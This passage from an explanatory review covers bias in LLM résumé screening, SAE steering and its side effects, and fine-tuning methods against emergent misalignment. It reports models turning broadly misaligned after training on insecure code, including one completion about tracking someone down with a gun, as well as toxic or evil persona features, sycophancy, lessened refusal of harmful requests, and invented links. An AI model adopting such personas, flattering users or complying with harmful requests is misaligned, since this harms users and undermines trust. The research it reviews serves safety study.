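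The two studies differ in ways that could explain why one edit transferred better. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. For each attribute, they estimated a single direction from many kinds of scenario and edited it at every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token. A set of 500 directions is more likely than a single direction to include details of the prompt's format as well as race. No experiment has separated these explanations, so an employer who changes the prompt should repeat the test.

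### Job descriptions, other groups and pay

Karvonen and Marks list several gaps in their tests. Their prompts usually had no detailed job description, although real screening nearly always involves one. They tested only Black and White candidates and men and women, and did not study age, disability, pregnancy or combinations of attributes. They could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but couldn't edit those models because they had no access to their activations.

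The missing job descriptions could matter a great deal. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small open models job adverts with varied wording. Adverts full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered female candidates' scores, and more cooperative wording partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-White candidates' scores. The job titles stayed the same in the race test but changed along with the wording in the gender test, for example from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, so some of the gender effect may come from the occupation. The researchers also explicitly told the models each candidate's race or gender, and identified this as the main cause of the gaps.

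The direction of bias depends on the model and the prompt. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented profiles for 6,007 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, had a callback rate 2.1 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, and 1.9 points higher for men than for women. No later model significantly favoured White or male candidates, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

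That last result is encouraging but limited. The models saw only each posting's employer, title, location and date, and the earlier experiments show that a model can look fair with a short prompt and biased with a longer one. An instruction or edit tuned to stop discrimination against one group could also worsen the bias in a model that already favours that group. The midpoint edit has the advantage that nobody needs to know which group the model favours.

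A model that chooses interviewees fairly may still be biased in later decisions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, whether to hire a candidate and what to pay. The models hired women more often than men with identical résumés, but most offered women less money. The pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar across all industries combined, though it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting. Neither an instruction about fairness nor a request for reasons reliably reduced the bias. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit only on interview decisions, so its effect on pay is unknown.

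### How training after pretraining changes the gaps

A language model first learns to predict text and then goes through post-training, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training appears to produce much of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. They gave each model 70,800 pairs of candidates with different qualifications, stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, and had the model choose one candidate from each pair.

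The researchers then fitted a formula to the choices:

log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

The differences include years of education, experience, skills and the three demographic attributes. In post-trained models, the weight for being female was 0.119. For a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, this makes the odds of choosing the woman e^0.119, or 1.13 to 1, so the models choose her about 53% of the time. Being female raised a candidate's odds about as much as an extra year of education. The weight for being Black was 0.079. The weight for disability was −0.066, so the models choose a disabled candidate over an otherwise identical candidate without a disability about 48% of the time.

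Across ten pairs of models compared before and after post-training, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, making both about five times as large. It also increased the disability penalty by 152%. But it increased the weights on qualifications too, by 235 to 352%. The models barely responded to qualifications before post-training, so an employer couldn't avoid the problem by using a model without it.

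In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants. They gave disabled applicants 41% fewer than applicants without disabilities, and women 4% more than men. The language models instead favored Black applicants over White applicants, favored women more strongly than the employers did, and penalized disabled applicants less, by about 6%.

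Wang and colleagues suggest that post-training data explains why disabled applicants fare worst. They examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model family with public training data. Conversations advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality. This fits the results, but nobody has retrained the model with more such conversations about disability to see whether the penalty disappears.

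### Bias that the interview rates do not show

A model with equal interview rates may still encode race in a form that could affect decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B, one of the models in the résumé experiments, on mortgage applications. The model approved applicants with names associated with Black and White Americans at the same rate. Yet the difference between the two groups' average activations grew through most of the network, and adding a multiple of this difference to the activations at middle layers could reverse nearly all the decisions.

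Moving approved White applicants towards the Black average made the model reject many of them, whereas moving approved Black applicants towards the White average had little effect. In Qwen2.5, a model from another family, the asymmetry was reversed. The researchers added the difference between the averages at 5 to 40 times its normal size, so the experiment shows that the network can respond to race, but not that it does so in ordinary use. The practical concern is that a small change might bring the bias out. Tripathy and Buckmann made the model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. They couldn't trace the difference between the averages to particular SAE features.

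Race could also affect decisions through a model's estimate of ability. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, subtracted average activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for statements of expertise. They added and subtracted this "competence" direction in a modified version of the résumé task:

| Model | Direction subtracted | Unedited | Direction added |
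|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The percentages are hiring rates. They changed substantially in all three models, although adding the direction had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. The candidate's race and gender also changed the position along this direction, even though hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

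The label "competence" may overstate what the direction represents in one of the models, Llama-3-8B. Rejected candidates often scored higher on the direction than accepted ones, and the model seemed to rely more on qualities such as teamwork. Steering along the direction raised the model's hiring rate, but that doesn't show that the model normally uses it to choose between candidates. The finding suggests that an engineer who edits race and gender should also check whether candidates who differ only in name still score differently on directions that affect hiring.

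### Whether disability should have no influence

Karvonen and Marks treat zero influence as the goal for race and gender, but this goal fits disability less well. Wang and colleagues point out that rules against race and sex discrimination centre on equal treatment, whereas the Americans with Disabilities Act also requires reasonable accommodation. An employer may have to treat a disabled applicant differently to assess them fairly.

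Suppose the applicant has a two-year employment gap due to a disability, and the model deducts 3 points for the gap and another point when the résumé mentions the disability. An edit that removes the influence of disability restores 1 point but not the other 3, because the gap is still on the résumé.

If the employer wants to disregard the gap, the explanation has to raise the score by 3 points over an unexplained gap. A standard audit would compare résumés with and without the mention of disability, find a 3-point difference and report a bias in favour of disabled people. A better counterfactual pair would be the résumé with the gap and its explanation, and the same résumé with no gap and no mention of disability. The accommodation works if both get the same score.

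Whether the law requires an employer to overlook a gap depends on the job and the circumstances. The duty to accommodate has had mixed results. Some studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that disabled people's employment and wages did not improve, or even fell, after the Act, partly because employers expected accommodation to be expensive.

Removing the direct penalty still seems worthwhile. Karvonen and Marks did not test their edit on disability, and its usual target, the midpoint, would be a poor choice because it would treat every applicant as halfway between disabled and not disabled. An engineer could instead move everyone to the average for applicants without a disability, which would leave most applicants' scores nearly unchanged. The employer would then need a separate way to handle explanations and requests for accommodation. For example, a recruiter could read them first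 and remove the gap from the version of the résumé that the model scores.

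## Side effects of adjusting bias-related features in Claude and Gemma

Karvonen and Marks measured how their edit affected interview rates and scores on a test of general knowledge. An edit aimed at race or gender could also change how a model treats older people, or how it answers questions unrelated to hiring. In October 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, looked for such side effects by strengthening and weakening SAE features one at a time.

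### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced. The researchers chose 29 of the model's millions of features, including ones labelled "gender bias awareness" and "multiple perspectives". They steered with each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20. A strength of 0 leaves the model unedited, and a negative strength pushes it away from the feature's concept.

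Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's MMLU scores, but the scores fell sharply outside that range. The same range worked for all 29 features, and the results were similar on a test about medical research.

*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of how outputs change as the "gender bias awareness" feature is strengthened. The researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". The unedited model offered six endings, one of which called the nurse "he". With the feature set to 5, it wrote a single ending with "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it discussed the shortage of men in primary school teaching instead of completing the sentence.

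The researchers then measured social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Its bias score rises when a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although texts about age don't necessarily activate the feature. Someone who trusted the label and turned this feature up to make the model fairer might have made it more biased.

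Adjusting features also changed answers to political questions in unexpected ways. Strengthening an anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. Adjusting a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

The "multiple perspectives" feature did roughly what its label suggests. Raising it from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing the model's accuracy on the BBQ questions. A "neutrality" feature lowered bias in all nine categories but also slightly reduced accuracy. The smaller changes could partly be noise, because the researchers estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question.

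### What activates a feature and what it does

Anthropic chose and labelled the features by the texts that activate them. These labels identify a topic but don't show whether strengthening a feature will make the model criticise stereotypes or repeat them. A feature that is active on discussions of sexism, for example, could do either. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect on the output to match the contexts that activate it.

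Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this mismatch in two Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 words that its direction most directly promotes. The feature's input score is the share of the words that most activate it that also appear on this list. Its output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the listed words more likely:

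output score = (1 − r/V) p after steering − (1 − r/V) p before steering

Here p is the probability of the listed word that ranks highest among the model's predictions, r is its rank, and V is the number of words the model can choose from. If steering raises the probability of "hair" from almost zero to 0.81 and makes it the top-ranked word, the output score is about 0.81.

A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the network, and high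 output scores were common in the last third.

An engineer can use the output score to discard unsuitable features with little compute, because it takes only one run of the model. On a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it.

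A high output score shows only that a feature promotes the expected words. The "gender bias awareness" feature made Claude write about gender, so it might score highly and still increase bias.

### Removing stereotypes and keeping name recognition

A selective edit changes the intended behaviour and leaves other behaviours alone. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether an edit could be selective within a single subject. They wanted Gemma-2-9B to stop linking professions to races and sexes but still recognise which groups use which names, an ability that a translator or search engine may need.

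Each prompt lists eight words and asks the model to write a label after each. In one task the words are names, which the model labels Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. In another they are professions, such as engineer and janitor, with the same labels. Two similar tasks use the labels male and female, and a fifth asks what level of education each profession has.

For names, the researchers measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the model's answers were from a reference:

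bias = Σ P log₂(P/R)

P is the share of answers that give a profession a certain label, and R is the reference share. For race and sex, R is the same for every label. If the model always labels engineers as Asian, the bias is log₂(1/0.25) = 2, the maximum with four labels. If half the labels are Asian and half White, the bias is 1. The published figure is an average over 41 professions.

Shan and Mueller compared two ways of choosing which features to ablate. One uses attribution scores, which here estimate how much setting a feature to zero would lower the log-probability of the model's answer. To calculate each score, they averaged the rate at which the log-probability changes with the feature, measured at several points between zero and the feature's actual value.

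The second method, correlation, selects features that are active when a label is present and inactive when it is absent, whether or not they influence the answer. It should therefore favour what Arad and colleagues call input features, while attribution should favour output features. With each method, Shan and Mueller set the top 100 features in each layer to zero.

| Features ablated | Accuracy on race of names | Race bias for professions |
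|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Name task, attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Name task, correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Name task, on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Profession task, attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Profession task, correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Ablating features that attribution had picked out on the name task gave the best result, reducing race bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. The same approach reduced gender bias by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy. Ablating features selected by correlation worked less well, and in the profession task it damaged name recognition and increased bias.

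In the fourth row, ablating only the features on both lists nearly doubled the bias, even though these features are a subset of those ablated in the second row. Some features apparently offset others, so the effect of ablating a group isn't the sum of the effects of ablating each feature alone.

The average also combines opposite effects for different professions. Ablating the name-task features lowered race bias by 1.27 for engineers and 1.45 for sheriffs, but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters.

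### Prior collapse

Attribution failed badly on education, where ablating the features with the highest attribution scores raised the measure of bias by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969. The reference for this measure is the real distribution of qualifications in each profession, from US labour statistics, because a profession's typical education is a fact the model should know.

Shan and Mueller call the cause prior collapse. Without the features, the model answered "bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. Before the edit, 75% of its answers for counsellors were master's degrees and 25% were bachelor's degrees. Afterwards, 86% were bachelor's degrees and the rest were high school. For teachers, the share of bachelor's degrees rose from 75% to 100%.

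Suppose the model starts with a score of 2 for "bachelor" and 1 for "master", whatever the profession, because bachelor's degrees are more common in its training data. For counsellors, some features add 2 points to "master", which then wins by 3 to 2. These features have high attribution scores because they decide the answer. Ablating them removes knowledge about professions and leaves the default answer, "bachelor", ahead by 2 to 1 for counsellors and everyone else.

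Ablating features chosen by correlation lowered the education measure by 30.7%. The average improved, but the answers for lawyers probably got worse. The unedited model gave lawyers a doctoral degree every time. After the edit, 29% of its answers for lawyers were bachelor's degrees and 29% were master's degrees. American lawyers normally need a professional law degree, which labour statistics group with doctorates. The edit also raised race bias by 3%. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it a "whac-a-mole dilemma" when reducing one bias amplifies another.

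Prior collapse is harder to notice for race and gender because the answers are compared with equal shares. An edit could move the answers towards equal shares by removing a stereotype or by making the model choose labels more randomly. The check on names helps rule out the second explanation, since a model that chose labels at random would also mislabel names.

### Reversed prompts and other tasks

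The success on race depended on the prompt format. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the word instead of after it, the race ablations substantially reduced name accuracy and increased race bias. They had scored the features for this format too, so reusing features from the first format doesn't explain the failure.

The features with the highest attribution scores were active on dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code, so a person reviewing features by hand, as in SHIFT, would have had little reason to connect them with race. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence, and competence as a proxy for race and sex. But the prompts are rigidly formatted lists, so some of the features may just help the model produce such lists. Ablating the features for gender and professions raised perplexity by 70.5%, a sign of messier output,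 compared with 3.4% for the best race edit.

The gender edit carried over to a different task. Winogender is a set of 720 sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the occupation, as with a male nurse. Ablating the attribution features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, and on the whole set from 78.5% to 81.4%. With features chosen in other ways, accuracy on the 240 sentences was 78.3% to 78.9%, so the method of choosing features mattered much less than it did for race.

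Results also varied with model size. In Gemma-2-2B, attribution reduced gender bias by about 24% and race bias by less than 4%, the reverse of the pattern in the larger model. The smaller model was much worse at recognising race from names, which makes its race results harder to interpret.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide selectivity into three parts that match these checks. An edit should preserve general abilities, such as fluency, and behaviour closely related to the target, such as recognising names. It should also preserve that related behaviour on unusual inputs. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, most of the edits passed the first two checks but failed the third.

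A lower bias score may not mean that a model gives fewer stereotyped answers. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in pretrained models and their fine-tuned versions. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones, and the aggregate scores hid this difference. Companies normally deploy fine-tuned models, so a test of an edit should count stereotyped, neutral and unrelated answers separately.

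### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Anthropic checked a handful of behaviours, as did Shan and Mueller. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B towards one behaviour affected 66 others. The behaviours include thoroughness, conciseness and admitting uncertainty, and come from work such as coding, tutoring and customer support.

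The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour from the difference between two averages, and kept the 47 to 52 directions per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. They then applied each direction at five strengths to 96 prompts, within a range that left the text readable. Another language model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. If the conciseness rating falls from 3.0 at one end of the range to 2.4 at the other, the side effect on conciseness is −0.6.

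Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points, so general disruption doesn't explain the effects. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. An engineer who steers towards initiative, for example, will probably also get longer explanations.

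Many side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of features where each feature significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

The ratings are the weakest part of the evidence. A second language model's ratings largely matched the first's, but when people rated answers for 15 of the main behaviours, their ratings reproduced the first model's ordering on only four. The study also didn't focus on social bias, so side effects might be more or less frequent for directions such as race and gender.

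### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Low similarity between two directions is no evidence that an edit is safe. Engineers sometimes check similarity because they assume that steering along one direction will affect the other only if the two are similar. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A direction's similarity to the one for refusing requests also failed to predict its effect on refusals. Similarity can't predict whether steering along A affects B more than steering along B affects A, because A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A.

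Their own forecast follows the edit through the network:

predicted effect of A on B = (W v_A) · r_B

Here v_A is the direction added to steer towards A, and r_B is a probe that reads B from the activations a few layers later. W is a table of numbers that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear at the later one. The researchers learned W and the probes from at most 2,039 unsteered answers per model. Measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers.

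Suppose v_A is (1, 0) and v_B is (0, 1). The two directions are at right angles, so a similarity check predicts no side effects. But suppose the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). If the probe for A reads the first number and the probe for B reads the second, steering towards A raises the B reading by 0.8, and steering towards B lowers the A reading by 0.5.

For behaviours left out when the researchers tuned the method, its forecasts had correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects. Plain similarity reached 0.14 to 0.28, and two sets of measurements on different prompts had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with each other. The forecasts were more useful for the direction of a change than for its size. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of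 cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. They were worse at predicting size than a simple list of which behaviours tend to be easily disturbed. An engineer could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but they miss too much to replace the tests.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, made similar forecasts for 300 individual SAE features in each of four models. Duan measured whether a feature pushes the output the same way in different texts, and how many other features it disturbs relative to its effect on the output. The forecasts used information available before steering, such as how close other features' directions are to the feature's own. In GPT-2-small, the features that Duan's method ranked as cleanest did better on both measures. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on consistency,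 and in Llama-3.1-8B only on disturbing fewer features. In Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. The most useful predictors differed between models, so an engineer would have to refit the forecast for each one.

Developers can also try to prevent side effects. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a replacement for part of one layer, with a penalty whenever steering it changed the behaviour they wanted to protect. Existing steering methods then did much less damage to the model's safety behaviour, including on datasets held out of training. The developer still has to know in advance which behaviour to protect, and Anthropic did not expect a gender feature to affect age bias.

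### Steering compared with prompting

Engineers can often change a model's behaviour just by asking it to behave differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of activation steering. The researchers used each method to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, with up to 500 concepts. A language model rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers also averaged 11 measures of side effects, including fluency, mathematics, truthfulness and social bias.

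No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The strongest, A-PSR, learns a direction for each concept and varies its strength from word to word. In the larger model, it raised the rating by 1.30 points but worsened the 11 measures by an average of 12% of their range. The finding about prompting doesn't depend much on weighting the measures equally. It held for more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, it held in about 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

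The researchers then repeated the test with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows three of the methods in Gemma-2-2B. The third method adds the difference between two groups' average activations.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept, English | Same, other languages | Loss of relevance to the question, English | Same, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
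| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The methods mostly kept their intended effect in the other languages, but their side effects grew. Of the 13 methods in the full comparison, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

SAE steering did poorly in this comparison, where the researchers chose features by their association with a concept. Choosing features by output score helps, but prompting scored about 1.07 in the benchmark Arad and colleagues used, roughly twice their best SAE result. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, so the ranking may still change.

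The tasks differ in a way that may explain why these results seem to conflict with the hiring experiments, in which anti-bias instructions failed in realistic prompts and an edit to the activations worked. Yang and colleagues asked for something that the model can visibly include in its answer. An anti-bias instruction requires the model to stop using a name, and the models in the hiring tests never acknowledged in their written reasons that the name had mattered. A model may be good at adding a topic on request but bad at removing an influence that it doesn't report.

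Prompts can also have off-target effects. In Anthropic's study, Durmus told Claude 3 Sonnet to hold various views on abortion, then asked it about immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% when the prompt expressed general support for abortion rights to 51.5% when it expressed general opposition to abortion. Stronger wording didn't always have a stronger effect. The model gave anti-abortion answers 83.0% of the time when told it generally opposed abortion, and 68.1% when told it strongly opposed abortion.

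An employer can reasonably start with an instruction, which takes little effort and usually does little damage, and test it with counterfactual pairs in the full prompt. If the gap remains, the employer has a reason to try an edit despite its greater risk of side effects. The size of that risk in hiring is unclear because Karvonen and Marks did not check age bias, fluency or most of the other behaviours that steering disturbed in these studies.

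## Choosing what a language model learns from fine-tuning

The steering experiments edited models after training. A developer about to fine-tune a model can instead try to keep it from learning an unwanted consideration, as the gradient penalties did for image classifiers.

Much of this research uses emergent misalignment as its test case, where training a model on bad examples from one narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on thousands of coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions that were not about code, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

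In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, for example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. But only two of the 12 open models they tested showed the effect in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters.

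One explanation is that the model already represents a malicious character, and adopting it makes the bad examples easier to predict. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found an SAE feature for a "toxic persona" that became more active after training on such examples. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) measured how the persona affects training error in Qwen2.5-32B before any fine-tuning. As the model's activations moved along a misaligned-persona direction, the error changed at a rate of −0.52 on insecure code and −0.37 on secure code, compared with about zero along a random direction. The persona therefore helps the model fit insecure code, although much of the benefit isn't specific to insecure code.

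### Ablating a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The developer first looks for directions that represent the unwanted concept, either among an SAE's features or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The developer then chooses by hand which directions to remove, ablates them throughout fine-tuning, and uses the fine-tuned model without the ablation.

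It may seem that the concept should return once the ablation stops. A small example shows why it need not. Suppose the training examples require the model to raise its score for a flawed answer by 4 points. Training can adjust two numbers: a, how strongly the model adopts a harmful persona, and b, how strongly it writes this particular kind of flawed code. The persona adds 2 points per unit and the specific skill adds 1:

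score = 2a + b

Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the score, so a grows twice as fast as b. Both start at zero, and training ends with a = 1.6 and b = 0.8. On a question about friendship, the coding skill is irrelevant, but the persona still adds 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 points to a harmful answer's score.

With the persona ablated, the score during training is just b. Changing a has no effect on the error, so the gradient for a is zero and a stays at 0. Training instead reduces the error by raising b to 4. When the engineer switches off the ablation, a is still 0, so nothing favours a harmful answer about friendship.

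According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut misaligned answers on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. They also tested a simpler version on the general Qwen2.5-32B, in which they ablated one direction, the average activations for misaligned answers minus the average for aligned ones. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction. Two more training runs gave similar results. The model still learned most of the narrow task, since 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random direction.

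In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Ablating the directions computed from these differences while training on harmful advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when an equal number of random directions were ablated.

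However, the model also stopped learning the narrow task, and its score for giving bad advice on the trained subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. In the small example, this would happen if there were no b, because giving reckless advice is part of the persona. An ablation could also block a useful skill that shares directions with an unwanted concept. Nadaf notes that the same judge's ratings determined both scores, so the drop is not fully independent evidence that the model lost the ability.

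The ablation's effect depended heavily on its timing. Applying it only after the model had become misaligned removed about a third of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the finished weights did not remove the misalignment.

Stopping training early may prevent misalignment without the developer having to find any directions. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most had nearly learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the progress on the task. In the other two, the last safe copy had made 75% and 87% of the progress. They acknowledge that concept ablation achieves a better trade-off on the two models where its developers tested it. But ablation requires work on each model's internals, while early stopping needs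 only a good test for misalignment.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Researchers can also prevent a model from learning a trait by supplying that trait during training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) and a tendency to invent facts. Each direction, called a persona vector, is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for responses that don't. Extracting one requires only a definition of the trait, according to the researchers' post, *Persona vectors monitoring and controlling character traits*.

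Preventative steering adds the persona vector throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. In the small example, adding one unit of the persona makes the score 2(a + 1) + b. That unit supplies 2 of the 4 points, so training is likely to increase a less.

Steering away from the persona has the opposite effect. The score becomes 2(a − 1) + b, so training has to make up the 2 points that the edit removes. The table shows where gradient descent ends in each case.

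| Edit during training | a (persona) | b (specific skill) | Push towards harmful answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Ablate the persona | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Steer towards it by 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Steer away from it by 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

Ablation and steering away both reduce the persona's influence while the edit is on. Ablation sets the persona to zero however large *a* becomes, but steering subtracts a fixed amount, which training can add back. Any amount training added remains when the engineer switches off the steering.

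Drake and Eberstadt observed this reversal when they trained models on bad medical advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering away from the persona raised the share of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. (An early version of the paper reported only one of these runs, in which the share rose from 24.0% to 51.2%.) In the 32B model, the share rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Steering away from random directions of the same size did not increase misalignment in either model.

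Their experiments cannot show that the choice of edit alone explains the reversal. The experiment in which ablation lowered misalignment trained the model on insecure code with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The experiment in which steering raised misalignment trained on medical advice and updated every weight. These differences could matter, because fine-tuning the 32B model on insecure code made 3.4% of its answers misaligned with LoRA but only 0.3% when training updated every weight.

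Drake and Eberstadt attribute the reversal mainly to the data. Insecure code isn't openly harmful, so they think the persona is an optional shortcut in learning to write it. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and they think the persona is part of how the model learns to give it. Nadaf's result suggests that the data isn't the whole explanation, since ablation also prevented misalignment from openly harmful advice. But Nadaf also used LoRA. A decisive test would compare ablation with steering away, using the same data and training method.

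### Finding out what preference data reward

All these methods require a developer to know which concept to block, but in ordinary post-training, the unwanted lesson may be hidden among hundreds of thousands of examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to look for such lessons before training begins.

In preference data, each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones, but the pairs don't include the reason one answer is better. If the preferred answers also contain more bold text, the model may learn to use bold text everywhere.

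The method runs an SAE over both answers and measures which features are more active in the preferred one. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers group features that tend to be active together. They then compare one kind of prompt with the rest of the data:

signal = average difference for these prompts − average difference for all other prompts

Suppose features for refusing a request are 0.3 less active on average in the preferred answers to unsafe requests, and 0.1 less active in preferred answers elsewhere. The signal is the first average minus the second, or −0.2, so training on the data would discourage refusals most for unsafe requests, where the developer probably wants them. Subtracting the second average removes patterns found across the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.

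A second version starts from a type of content in the answers and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it. The researchers tested both versions on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, by training Llama-3.1-8B on it and measuring how the model's answers changed. The second version's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in these changes. The first version, which starts from prompts, explained 58%, probably because many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data.

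The search found several lessons that a developer probably wouldn't choose. Some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training. Other examples encouraged the model to flatter people who proposed speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links when discussing sensitive subjects. Nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented.

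### Explaining a concept away

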